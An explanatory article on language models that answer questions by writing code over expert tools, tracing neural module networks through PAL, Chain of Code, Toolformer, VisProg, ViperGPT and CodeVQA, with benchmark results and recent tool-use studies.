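# ViperGPT and language models that answer questions by writing code over expert tools

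## Answering a question by running a program: the idea and its first form

Visual question answering means answering an ordinary-language question about a picture or video. In some systems, a language model writes a short program for each question, and the system runs that program on the picture. The program can call other software, such as a model that finds objects, a model that estimates depth, or a database, and it can do arithmetic. The best-known system of this kind is *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), from Columbia University, in which a language model writes Python code that calls ready-made vision models. Coding agents in 2026 use much the same arrangement with databases and online services.

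The idea predates the language models that made it practical. Its first form, the neural module network, dates from 2015 and 2016, and that network's difficulties explain much about the later systems.

### One question, answered two ways

Suppose a photograph shows two skiers, and someone asks whether their jackets are the same color. Answering requires some seeing (finding the skiers and identifying the color of each jacket) and a little reasoning (comparing the two colors). An end-to-end model, a single network that goes from image and question straight to an answer, does all of this in one computation and outputs "yes" or "no". If the answer is wrong, the output doesn't show why. The network may have missed a skier, misidentified a color, or produced the most likely answer to questions worded that way. Hudson and Manning (2019) pointed out in *GQA* that most tomatoes are red and most tables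 are wooden, so a model can get many test questions right while making little use of the image.

A program for the same question might look like this:

```python
skiers = find(image, "skier")
color_1 = ask(skiers[0], "What color is the jacket?")
color_2 = ask(skiers[1], "What color is the jacket?")
return "yes" if color_1 == color_2 else "no"
```

Anyone can print what each line produced and find the line that failed. But the program crashes if `find` returns only one skier, and it answers "no" if `ask` returns "navy" for one jacket and "blue" for the other.

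The functions `find` and `ask` run expert models, which are pretrained models that each do one job. A tool is anything the program can call, including expert models, databases and ordinary functions. The language model reads about the tools in an API (application programming interface) specification, which lists each tool's name, inputs, outputs and purpose but omits its code. Surís and colleagues say they omit the code because a language model can take in only so much text at once, and because engineers can then swap in a better detector without changing how the programs call it.

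Most prompts of this kind also contain in-context examples, which here are questions paired with the programs that answer them. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) explain the mechanism with a translation example in *Visual Programming*, their paper on the VisProg system. If a prompt gives the language model GPT-3 two English greetings with their French equivalents, then "good evening" alone, the model continues with "bonsoir" without any retraining.

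Researchers disagree on whether a system that depends on such examples is "zero-shot", meaning that it works without training on the task. Surís and colleagues call ViperGPT zero-shot because it never trains on images from the task. Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, object that ViperGPT's prompts contain between 10 and 16 hand-written examples per dataset, and that writing them takes skilled programmers. Their objection is reasonable, since somebody may have to write new examples whenever the dataset, the tools or the language model changes. Both usages persist, so interpreting a "zero-shot" score requires checking the prompt.

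Two equations cover the whole family of systems. They come from Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, and Surís and colleagues adopted them with one letter changed:

z = π(q)

r = φ(x, z)

The program generator π takes the question q and produces a program z. The execution engine φ runs z on the image or video x and produces the result r. Johnson and colleagues wrote a instead of r, where a was an answer from a fixed list. In ViperGPT, the result can also be a piece of the image. The first equation does not include x because the generator writes the whole program with no information about the image. That is why the skier program relies on there being at least two skiers in the image.

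### Neural module networks

In 2015 no language model could write such a program on request. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, used a grammar parser for the planning and small neural networks, the modules, for the steps. Most of the modules work on heatmaps over the image, which are high wherever something relevant lies. There are five types:

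- `attend[dog]` takes the image and outputs a heatmap that should be high over dogs.
- `re-attend[above]` takes a heatmap and moves it, in this case upward.
- `combine[and]` merges two heatmaps, in this case keeping the regions that are high in both.
- `classify[color]` takes the image and a heatmap and outputs a probability for each possible answer.
- `measure[is]` does the same from a heatmap alone, which is enough for existence and counting.

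An off-the-shelf parser first identifies the grammatical relations between the words in the question. A script trims these to a short expression, so that "is there a circle next to a square" becomes `is(circle, next-to(square))`. Fixed rules then turn the expression into the network's layout, which specifies which modules to use and how to connect them. The innermost terms become `attend` modules. Intermediate terms become `re-attend` if they have one input and `combine` if they have two. The outermost term becomes `measure` for a yes-or-no question and `classify` for anything else.

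The question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" translates into five modules. Two `attend` modules produce heatmaps locating red things and circles. Then `re-attend[above]` shifts the circle heatmap upward, `combine[and]` keeps the part that overlaps the red heatmap, and `measure[is]` checks whether anything remains.

The training data contain only images, questions and answers. At the start, `attend[dog]` has weights as arbitrary as those of `attend[couch]`, and nothing marks it as the module for finding dogs. But the same `attend[dog]` is part of the networks for "where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?", and the hope was that locating dogs would be the one behavior that helps with all such questions.

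Andreas and colleagues tested the module network on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about colored shapes that they made for the purpose. It answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for an end-to-end network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. When trained without any six-module questions, it still answered 89.7% of them correctly. It did less well on the VQA dataset, which contains questions that people wrote about real images. The module network alone reached 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a network that used the question and no image. Combined with a question-only network, it reached 55.1% on the final test, one point above the best earlier system. Andreas and colleagues attributed the weaker results on VQA partly to the dataset, where most questions need only one or two facts from the image.

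### Learning the layout as well

The parser was a weak point. It turned "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)`. It failed altogether on CLEVR, a large dataset of computer-generated questions about rendered geometric objects, such as whether the thing behind the large sphere has the same material as the small cube. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), the follow-up by Andreas and colleagues, trained the model to choose a layout, but a parser still proposed the three to ten candidates.

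Johnson and colleagues replaced the parser with a program generator, a recurrent network that takes in the question word by word and outputs a sequence of function names. Each function has a known number of inputs, so the sequence determines exactly one tree. They also gave nearly all the modules the same generic architecture and relied on training to specialize them.

If every training question comes with its correct program, both halves are easy to train. Question-program pairs train the generator, and images with programs and answers train the modules. Without the programs, the generator is harder to train. Picking a function name is an all-or-nothing choice, so backpropagation, the usual way of tracing an error back through a network to adjust its weights, cannot pass through it. Johnson and colleagues instead used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a program, runs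 it, and makes that program more likely if the answer is right. Training this way from scratch is very hard, because the generator has to find the right program while the modules are still untrained, and the modules have to learn from programs that may be unrelated to the question.

As a compromise, a small set of correct programs trains the generator, the generator's output then trains the modules, and REINFORCE finally tunes the two together.

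| System on CLEVR | Correct programs in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 18,000 | 95.4% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Best end-to-end baseline | none | 73.2% |
| People | – | 92.6% |

Hu, Andreas and colleagues showed in *Learning to Reason* (2017) that searching for layouts works better when the system first learns to imitate existing ones. Their system scored 69.0% on CLEVR when it searched from scratch, 78.9% when it only imitated layouts that hand-written rules had derived from CLEVR's own programs, and 83.7% when it imitated those layouts first and then searched.

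### Why the approach stalled

CLEVR comes with programs because a computer generated its questions. Writing programs by hand for questions that people ask takes a lot of work, so for the VQA photographs Hu and colleagues went back to using a parser to produce layouts for their model to imitate. The model scored 64.9%, only slightly above the 64.7% of the 2016 VQA challenge winner, which had no modules. Unlike the winner, it also produced a layout that one could inspect.

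The learned generators also tended to write programs like those in their training data. When Johnson and colleagues trained theirs only on short CLEVR questions, its accuracy on long ones was 55.3%, below the 64.3% of an end-to-end network, because it kept writing programs that were too short. Other questions could not be written as programs at all. For example, "What color is the object with a unique shape?" needs a loop over shapes and a condition, and the function list had neither.

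In *Systematic Generalization* (2018), Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues tested a more basic question, whether training finds the right structure when nobody supplies it. They used images of scattered letters and digits, with questions such as whether an A is left of a B. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each left-hand character with just one partner, and the test used all the other pairs. Modules arranged in a tree, with one for each character and a third for the relation, solved it almost perfectly, while the same modules in a chain did barely better than chance. When training had to choose the structure, it did not settle on the tree if the tree's initial probability was 0.1, and the error rate ended at 32% or 48% depending on the module type. With an initial probability of 0.9, the error rate fell below 1%. Training also did poorly at learning which question word should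 steer which module, with an average error of 27%.

Andreas and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues had both published heatmaps in which modules seemed to do what their names described. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured whether modules did so in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, using sentences about pairs of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", `find[dogs]` should mark every dog and `filter[black]` should keep the black ones. In their basic network, `find` missed a dog that was not black because it was also doing the job of `filter`, but the final answer was still correct.

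They drew the correct boxes for 536 examples and scored each module's output with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a module picks most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The most accurate module network answered 71.2% of questions correctly, but its F1 was 0.11, when the best attainable value was 0.89. Parsing errors did not cause the low F1, because every network ran on a correct program. One cause was a counting module with access to image features, which could do the finding and filtering itself. Using a simpler counter, first training `find` and `filter` on labeled boxes, and hiding irrelevant words from each module together raised F1 to 0.47, with 68.7% accuracy. The more faithful networks did not generalize better on photographs, so the reason to want faithfulness there is to be able to trust and debug the program.

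VisProg and ViperGPT avoid the joint training by using expert models already trained for specific tasks and a general language model to write the programs. Surís and colleagues conclude that ViperGPT "guarantees faithfulness by construction", which is true in the sense that `find` does call an object detector, but the detector can still be wrong. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) converts a VisProg program into a graph of probabilities, so that errors in the final answer can again be used to train the models inside it.

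### The benchmarks, and how to score a box

A handful of test sets recur in the literature on these systems.

- GQA has 22 million computer-generated questions about 113,000 photographs, with a balanced selection of 1.7 million. "Are the napkin and the cup the same color?" is typical. Hudson and Manning put human accuracy at 89.3%.
- RefCOCO asks for the box around the object that a phrase describes. The phrases come from a two-player game, which *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) describes: one player wrote a phrase and the other had to click on the right object. RefCOCO+ bans location words, so "the man in the yellow polka-dotted shirt" is allowed and "the second man from the left" is not. ViperGPT's scores are for the part named test A, whose images show several people, according to *Grounding Referring Expressions in Images by Variational Context* (2017).
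- OK-VQA consists of questions that the image alone cannot settle, as *OK-VQA* (2019) defines them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) counts 14,055 of them.
- NExT-QA has about 52,000 questions on 5,440 videos, many of them about causes and the order of events. In the multiple-choice version, Xiao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *NExT-QA*, offer five answers to questions like why a toddler was crying.
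- NLVRv2, also written NLVR2, shows two photographs and a sentence, and asks whether the sentence is true of them. People wrote the sentences, and *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) lists numbers, quantifiers and negation among the difficulties.
- TallyQA is about counting. *TallyQA* (2018) separates simple questions from complex ones, such as how many men are wearing glasses when some are not.

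Most of these can be scored by checking whether the answer is correct. A predicted box is harder to score because it won't match the true one to the pixel. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 10 by 10 and the predicted box is the same size but 2 units too far to the right, they share 8 × 10 = 80 and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. If the prediction is 5 units off, the IoU falls to 50/150, or about 0.33.

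A benchmark score can be the average IoU over all images, or the share of images where IoU passes a threshold, commonly 0.5. For example, three predictions with IoUs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 average 0.53, but two of the three, or 67%, pass the 0.5 threshold. Surís and colleagues label their RefCOCO column "IoU" but call the same numbers accuracy in the caption, whereas Stanic and colleagues state that they evaluate RefCOCO by IoU.

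## Handing arithmetic and logic to an interpreter

Neural module networks had to learn counting and comparison from training data, although one line of ordinary code can do either exactly. In November 2022, two research groups had language models write such code to answer word problems and questions about tables, with no images involved. The language model still had to work out which calculation a question called for, but no longer had to do the calculation itself.

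### Right method, wrong number

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and has no built-in calculator. In 2022, the usual way to improve its answers to word problems was chain-of-thought prompting. The examples in the prompt include written-out reasoning, so the model writes out its own steps before answering.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped a great deal, but it left the arithmetic to the model. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case, which asks what a buyer pays for a bag marked $140 with a 5% discount. With direct prompting, the examples in the prompt show only questions and answers, so the model has to produce the number immediately. With chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's Codex model wrote that the buyer pays 95% of the price and correctly gave 95% of 140 as 133. When the marked price was $3,921,772.0722, Codex reasoned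 in the same way but answered $3,730,654.0682, almost $5,000 too high.

The third way is to have the model write code such as this:

```python
marked_price = 3921772.0722
discount = 0.05
answer = marked_price * (1 - discount)
```

Python runs the code and returns 3,725,683.47, the correct price to the nearest cent. The model had to translate the discount into multiplication by one minus the rate, but Python did the arithmetic.

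Gao and colleagues compared Codex's reasoning on 25 word problems before and after making the numbers larger. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases, so they concluded that arithmetic was the main source of error. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, point out that small error rates also compound. A Python loop handles 50 additions as easily as two, but a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of getting all 50 right.

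### PAL and Program of Thoughts

In PAL (program-aided language models), each in-context example pairs a question with a Python program that solves it, sometimes with comments explaining the steps, but without the final answer. Given a new question, the model writes a whole program, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it once. In the notation z = π(q), r = φ(x, z), the language model is π, the Python interpreter is φ, and there is no image x.

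Gao and colleagues used Codex for both methods in this comparison:

| Task | Chain-of-thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-HARD (the same with larger numbers) | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Counting the items of one kind in a list | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Colors and positions of objects in a row | 86.3% | 95.1% |
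| Working out dates | 64.8% | 76.2% |

Direct prompting solved 19.7% of GSM8K. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting.

The GSM-HARD result needs some care because most of the dataset's answers came from PAL's own programs. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. If a PAL program had answered the original question correctly, they ran it with the new number and took the output as the right answer. A program that had been right by luck would therefore have put a wrong answer into the key. They checked 25 programs and found no such case, and such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. The replacements also made some questions absurd, such as one about a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, 9,318,738 of them red.

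To test whether PAL's gain came from running the code or from better reasoning while writing it, Gao and colleagues had Codex write the program and then predict its output itself. It solved only 23.2% of GSM8K this way, so most of PAL's advantage depended on the interpreter. The form of the program also mattered. The score was 47.8% when the examples computed everything in a single expression. In a separate test, replacing meaningful variable names with single letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%. Meaningful names seem to help the model keep track of what each number stands for, though they don't affect how the program runs.

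The model also has to be good enough at writing code. With OpenAI's older text-davinci-001, PAL solved 8.6% of GSM8K and chain-of-thought prompting solved 26.5%. With text-davinci-002, PAL solved 65.8% and chain-of-thought prompting 46.9%.

Program of Thoughts, published shortly after PAL, is nearly the same method. Its programs can also call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations, so the model can write down the equation for an unknown interest rate and have SymPy solve it. For some multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues give the program's output back to the language model for a final step. For example, if a program finds that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, the model still has to turn that into a time of day and pick the matching option.

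The largest gains were on questions about company accounts, where numbers often run into the millions. On the FinQA dataset, Codex scored 40.4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 64.5% with Program of Thoughts, even though Chen and colleagues accepted chain-of-thought answers that were off by up to 0.1%. On GSM8K, the score rose from 63.1% with chain-of-thought to 71.6% with Program of Thoughts. Taking the most common of 40 sampled answers nearly closed the gap on GSM8K (78.0% against 80.0%) but left it at about 24 points on FinQA. Voting can remove occasional errors, but probably not a calculation that the model gets wrong nearly every time. Without code, GPT-4 did much better than Codex, but writing programs still raised its scores from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA.

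Giving the model a calculator did not have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues used one to correct the equations in Codex's written reasoning, its GSM8K score rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way the correction is applied to text the model has already written.

### What exact execution guarantees

Gao and colleagues say that PAL's answer is "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". This guarantee applies only to running the program (φ), so the answer can still be wrong if the language model makes a mistake in writing it (π).

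"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" opens with a word problem that a chain-of-thought answer gets wrong. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The problem asks how many loaves are left. The answer correctly adds up the sales to 132, then computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the returned loaves should have been added, which gives 74. A program containing the same expression would also return 62, without an error message.

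Chen and colleagues looked at 198 questions that Program of Thoughts had got wrong in TAT-QA, a dataset of financial tables and text. In 47% of them, the program put a wrong value into a variable, for example by taking the wrong figure from the table. In 33%, the program had the right values but the wrong calculation, and 15% had both errors. They judged the remaining 5% of answers to be correct after all. They listed no mistakes in executing the arithmetic.

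ViperGPT's programs rely on the same property when they compare and count with ordinary Python operators, but the values they use come from vision models, which can make mistakes.

### Lines that Python cannot run

PAL works only if every step can be written as code. To count the fruits in a list of an orange, a violin, two peaches and a pepper, a program would need a function like `is_fruit`, which has no short, reliable implementation. In PAL's counting examples, the language model itself decides which items to count while writing the program, and Python only adds up the numbers.

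*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) lets the model write a call such as `is_fruit(object)` without defining the function. The system tries each line of the program in turn in Python. If Python raises an error, the language model gets the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and predicts their values after that line. Python then continues from those values. This lets Python run a loop in which the model decides whether a peach is a fruit.

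Li and colleagues tested which parts of this matter, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They ran it on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that range from long sums to detecting sarcasm.

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16% | 55% |
| Chain-of-thought | 63% | 72% |
| Code that the model simulates, final answer only | 22% | 57% |
| Code that the model simulates, tracking the variables | 45% | 63% |
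| Code that only Python runs | 71% | 48% |
| Chain of Code (Python, with the model as fallback) | 71% | 84% |

On GSM8K the fallback adds nothing, because Python alone is enough for such problems. The model does much worse when it simulates the code than when the interpreter runs it, even if it writes down every variable after every line. Gao and colleagues likewise found that Codex did badly at predicting the output of its own programs.

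On BIG-Bench Hard, Python alone scored zero on 11 of the 23 tasks because it could not run the programs for them. The fallback helps on these tasks, but it mostly brings the system back to the level of written reasoning. Chain of Code and chain-of-thought prompting both averaged 74% on the tasks mainly about language, while Chain of Code led by 95% to 71% on the algorithmic tasks. PAL's guarantee no longer holds for the simulated lines, because the model can misjudge whether something is a fruit or whether a sentence is sarcastic.

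Li and colleagues also tried Chain of Code on a robot arm. The programs called an object detector and used the language model for decisions such as which objects belonged in the compost.

### Single calls inserted into text

Other researchers gave language models tools without having them write programs. In *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022), the model writes the name of a tool and an input for it, followed by a marker. The surrounding software then runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model goes on to write its answer. The model makes only one call per question, but that call can contain several operations. For a question about the average of three test scores, the input is the complete formula, `Divide(Add(85, Add(88, 95)), 3)`.

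TALM learns to make these calls from a small set of worked examples, about 2,000 for its math dataset. After training on those, the model tries calls on other training questions with known answers. Parisi and colleagues add the calls that led to correct answers to the training data and train the model again.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did without known answers. In a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, Toolformer can insert `Calculator(400 / 1400)`, receive 0.29 and continue with "29%". To create training data, a language model first proposes many such calls at various places in ordinary web text. Schick and colleagues then run the calls and keep those that meet the condition

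L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow when given the call and its result. L⁻ is the same measure without the result, either with no call at all or with the call alone, whichever predicts better. A call stays in the data only if its result improves the prediction by at least the margin τ. Useful calls can be rare. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

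Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters, solved 40.4% of the word problems in the ASDiv dataset. It solved 14.8% with its tool calls switched off, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%. PAL solved 79.6%, but it used a different model, Codex, so the gap between PAL and Toolformer doesn't show how much writing programs helped.

More fundamentally, the two approaches differ in what they can express. Toolformer's calculator has only the four basic operations, and in testing Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input. Toolformer also cannot pass the output of one tool to another, because the calls in its training data were generated independently of each other. Some questions in their tests would have required getting today's date from the calendar and then using it in a search. A program can pass results between tools using variables. The program about the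 two skiers' jackets passes what `find` returns to `ask` and then compares the two answers.

### Interpreters and models trained to reason at length

Gao and colleagues mentioned that a model could run its program in pieces and read each result before writing the next piece, but they used a single run for simplicity. Many reasoning models now run code in pieces, as do coding agents. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model that alternates between reasoning in words and writing code for a persistent interpreter, receiving each output or error message before it continues. Developers have also trained models to do this with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces this development back to PAL and Program of Thoughts.

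These models write out long reasoning before answering and are far better at arithmetic than Codex was, so their need for Python is less obvious. The clearest evidence that an interpreter still helps comes from problems that require a large search. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 329 problems, such as coloring a graph with a limited number of colors. The models had to produce a solution that satisfied every constraint or correctly state that none existed. When given tools, they could use Python and general-purpose solvers, programs that search for ways to satisfy a set of logical constraints.

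| Model | Without tools | With Python and solvers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% |

The average gain was 28 points for the six models from OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok families, and about 20 points for all twelve models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, gained the most, and Pati and colleagues infer from this that tools can partly replace long reasoning. Without tools, Sonnet correctly judged in 72.0% of cases whether a solution existed, but it often failed to produce a valid one. Cutting the limit on tool calls from eight rounds to four lowered some models' scores by up to 37 points.

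On an easier set of the same kind of problem, the tools helped much less. GPT-5.5 rose from 87.6% to 91.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 82.7% to 71.8%. The benefit also depends on the type of mathematics. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that an interpreter let reasoning models solve a wider range of problems and shortened their reasoning, but that geometry gained the least of four problem types. Chen and colleagues also found little difference on geometry in 2022.

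Some evidence suggests that tools reduce accuracy on simple word problems. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had six leading models answer each GSM8K question eight times without tools, then eight times with them. With tools, average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on questions that a model had solved at least half the time without them, but rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the rest.

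Part of both changes is probably an artifact of how Zeng and colleagues sorted the questions. They used the same no-tool scores for sorting and for the baseline, so good luck put some questions in the "easy" group and bad luck put others in the "hard" group. Repeating the test without tools would have moved both averages toward the middle. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on its easy questions while making only about one tool call per ten questions, so it is hard to attribute the loss to the tools alone.

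Results on competition problems depend on the software around the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tool descriptions from two agent frameworks, each running two models on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Average accuracy fell in three of the four combinations of model and test in the framework ZeroClaw, but rose in three of the four in OpenCode. In OpenCode, the model Kimi got 116 of 120 attempts at the AIME problems right without tools and 104 with them. However, it solved only 29 of the 30 problems at least once without tools, and all 30 with them.

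Tools can hurt a model's performance by distracting it. *AdaTIR* (2026) classified the errors of a baseline model trained to use tools, excluding problems that the improved model also failed. On AIME, 57.7% of these errors came after a tool returned unexpected output and the model began debugging its code and lost track of the problem. On GSM8K, the share was 9.2%. PAL could not fail this way because its language model never received the program's output.

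## VisProg and other systems that planned over tools

PAL's programs needed only Python, but a program about a photograph also has to call vision models. In VisProg, which Gupta and Kembhavi released in November 2022, the same month as PAL, GPT-3 writes such programs in a small custom language. In some other systems from late 2022 and the first half of 2023, the language model writes ordinary code, and in others it writes only a list of tools to run.

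### How VisProg works

VisProg's prompt consists of examples with hand-written programs, followed by the new instruction. The prompt doesn't separately describe VisProg's tools, which are called modules, so GPT-3 has to infer what each one does from the examples and from descriptive names such as `CropLeft`.

Every line calls one module and stores the result in a variable. For the question "Is the umbrella to the left of the bench red?", a program could look like this:

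```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='bench')
IMAGE0=CropLeft(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='What color is the umbrella?')
ANSWER1=Eval("'yes' if {ANSWER0} == 'red' else 'no'")
RESULT=ANSWER1
```

A custom interpreter runs the program. It keeps a table of variables, which at first contains only the photograph, under the name `IMAGE`. For each line, it looks up the inputs in the table, calls the module and adds the output to the table.

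| Line | What happens | New entry in the table |
|---|---|---|
| `Loc` | An object detector looks for a bench | `BOX0`: the box around the bench |
| `CropLeft` | Ordinary code cuts out the area to the left of the box | `IMAGE0`: the smaller picture |
| `Vqa` | A question-answering model looks at the smaller picture | `ANSWER0`: "red" |
| `Eval` | Python evaluates the expression with "red" filled in | `ANSWER1`: "yes" |
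| `RESULT` | The interpreter returns the answer | `RESULT`: "yes" |

The question-answering model only has to name a color in a picture that probably contains one umbrella, without interpreting the phrase "to the left of the bench".

VisProg has 20 modules. Gupta and Kembhavi list 19 of them by task. The twentieth would be the `RESULT` line, which *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* counts as a module.

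| Job | Modules |
|---|---|
| Finding objects, faces or regions | `Loc`, `FaceDet`, `Seg` |
| Answering a question about a picture | `Vqa` |
| Matching regions to a description or a list of names | `Select`, `Classify` |
| Looking up facts | `List` |
| Cropping | `Crop`, `CropLeft`, `CropRight`, `CropAbove`, `CropBelow` |
| Counting and logic | `Count`, `Eval` |
| Changing or labeling the picture | `Replace`, `ColorPop`, `BgBlur`, `Emoji`, `Tag` |

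Some of these are thin wrappers around large models. `Vqa` runs ViLT, a model trained to answer questions about single images, and `Replace` uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint over a region. `List` sends a query back to GPT-3, which the system uses as its store of facts. To label the main characters of a TV series in a photograph, a program finds the faces, gets a list of the characters from GPT-3, matches faces to names and writes the names on the picture. If two faces get the same name, `Classify` keeps only the better match.

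Each module also has a method that draws its inputs and outputs as a piece of a web page. The interpreter joins the pieces into a record of the whole run, which Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. From this record, a user can see, for example, that the detector put its box around a table instead of the bench, but not why it did so.

### VisProg's results

Gupta and Kembhavi tested VisProg on a subset of GQA to save on GPT-3 fees, using up to 20 questions from each of about 100 question types. For NLVRv2, they used the full public test set.

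| Method | GQA subset | NLVRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ViLT answering the question directly | 47.8% | – |
| ViLT fine-tuned on NLVRv2 | – | 76.3% |
| VisProg, randomly drawn examples | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| VisProg, hand-picked examples | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| VisProg, majority vote over five runs | 50.5% | 62.4% |

VisProg scored 50.5% on GQA, 2.7 points above ViLT, its own question-answering module, which scored 47.8%. Little of that gain came from writing programs alone. With one set of randomly drawn prompt examples, VisProg beat ViLT by only 0.4 points. The rest came from voting over five runs, each with different examples, while ViLT answered once. A single run with a hand-picked prompt did nearly as well as voting, but four of that prompt's 20 examples were included to cover mistakes VisProg had made on validation questions.

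On NLVRv2, where random guessing gets half the statements right, VisProg scored 14 points below the fine-tuned model. VisProg was at a disadvantage because none of its components had been trained on pairs of images. ViLT's question-answering version takes one image at a time, so the program has to run it on each photograph separately and combine the answers in an `Eval` expression.

The other two tasks had no standard benchmark. For tagging, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote 100 instructions that required outside knowledge, covering 253 objects in 46 images. VisProg's F1 was 63.7% when both the box and the name had to be right, and 80.6% for the boxes alone. For editing, they judged by hand the results of 107 instructions, such as hiding someone's face behind an emoji, and counted 59.8% as correct. They ignored visual flaws in replaced objects as long as the content was right.

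They then read the step records and reworded instructions to avoid the errors they saw. For example, `List` needed "most recent CEO of IBM" rather than "CEO of IBM", and the detector did better with "kitchen appliance" than with "item". Rewording raised the F1 for tagging from 63.7% to 75.7% and the accuracy of editing from 59.8% to 66.4%. These gains were measured on the same images whose errors had prompted the changes, so they show how well a person can correct the system using the records, not how accurate it would be on new images. The study also did not include a comparison with people who reworded instructions without seeing the records.

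For *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan and colleagues ran VisProg with newer models, using DeepSeek-V3 to write the programs and a small vision-language model, InternVL1.5-2B, to answer the questions. This version scored 78.2% on NLVRv2 without training, more than the fine-tuned ViLT of 2022. On the standard GQA test set it scored 56.3%, but the same vision model scored 63.2% when it answered the questions directly. The programs had slightly helped a weak question-answering model, but they clearly held back this stronger one. Using a newer detector and question-answering model gave about the same score (56.2%). Training the vision models through the programs raised it to between 58% and 59%, still below the untrained vision model on its own. Faulty programs had been the largest source of VisProg's errors on GQA in 2022, but they were rare in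 the new runs, where the vision models caused most errors.

### CodeVQA: Python over three vision functions

CodeVQA, which Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation*, introduced, has Codex write full Python programs. Python's own interpreter runs them. The prompt documents only three vision functions:

- `query` answers a question about an image. It captions the parts of the image that seem relevant, and a language model then answers from the captions.
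- `get_pos` returns the coordinates of the point that best matches a phrase.
- `find_matching_image` picks the image in a set that best matches a phrase.

One of their example questions is whether the carriage is to the right of a horse. A program for it could be:

```python
if query(image, "Is there a horse?") == "yes":
    carriage_x, carriage_y = get_pos(image, "carriage")
    horse_x, horse_y = get_pos(image, "horse")
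    answer = "yes" if carriage_x > horse_x else "no"
else:
    answer = "no"
```

If there is no horse, Python skips the lines that would look for its position, whereas VisProg's interpreter always runs every line. When a CodeVQA program crashes, the system passes the original question to `query` and returns its answer.

Subramanian and colleagues criticize VisProg and ViperGPT for not separating the benefit of writing programs from the benefits of the language model, the examples and the vision models. They isolate the effect of the programs better by comparing their own system, CodeVQA, with a baseline that runs `query` on the whole question, using the same models and the same way of choosing examples. CodeVQA scored 49.0% on GQA against the baseline's 46.6%, and 64.0% on NLVRv2 against 63.4%. The gap was wider on COVR, a dataset of questions about sets of images, where CodeVQA scored 50.7%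 and the baseline 45.8%. On COVR, a program can loop over the images and query them one by one, while the baseline has to answer from the captions of all the images at once.

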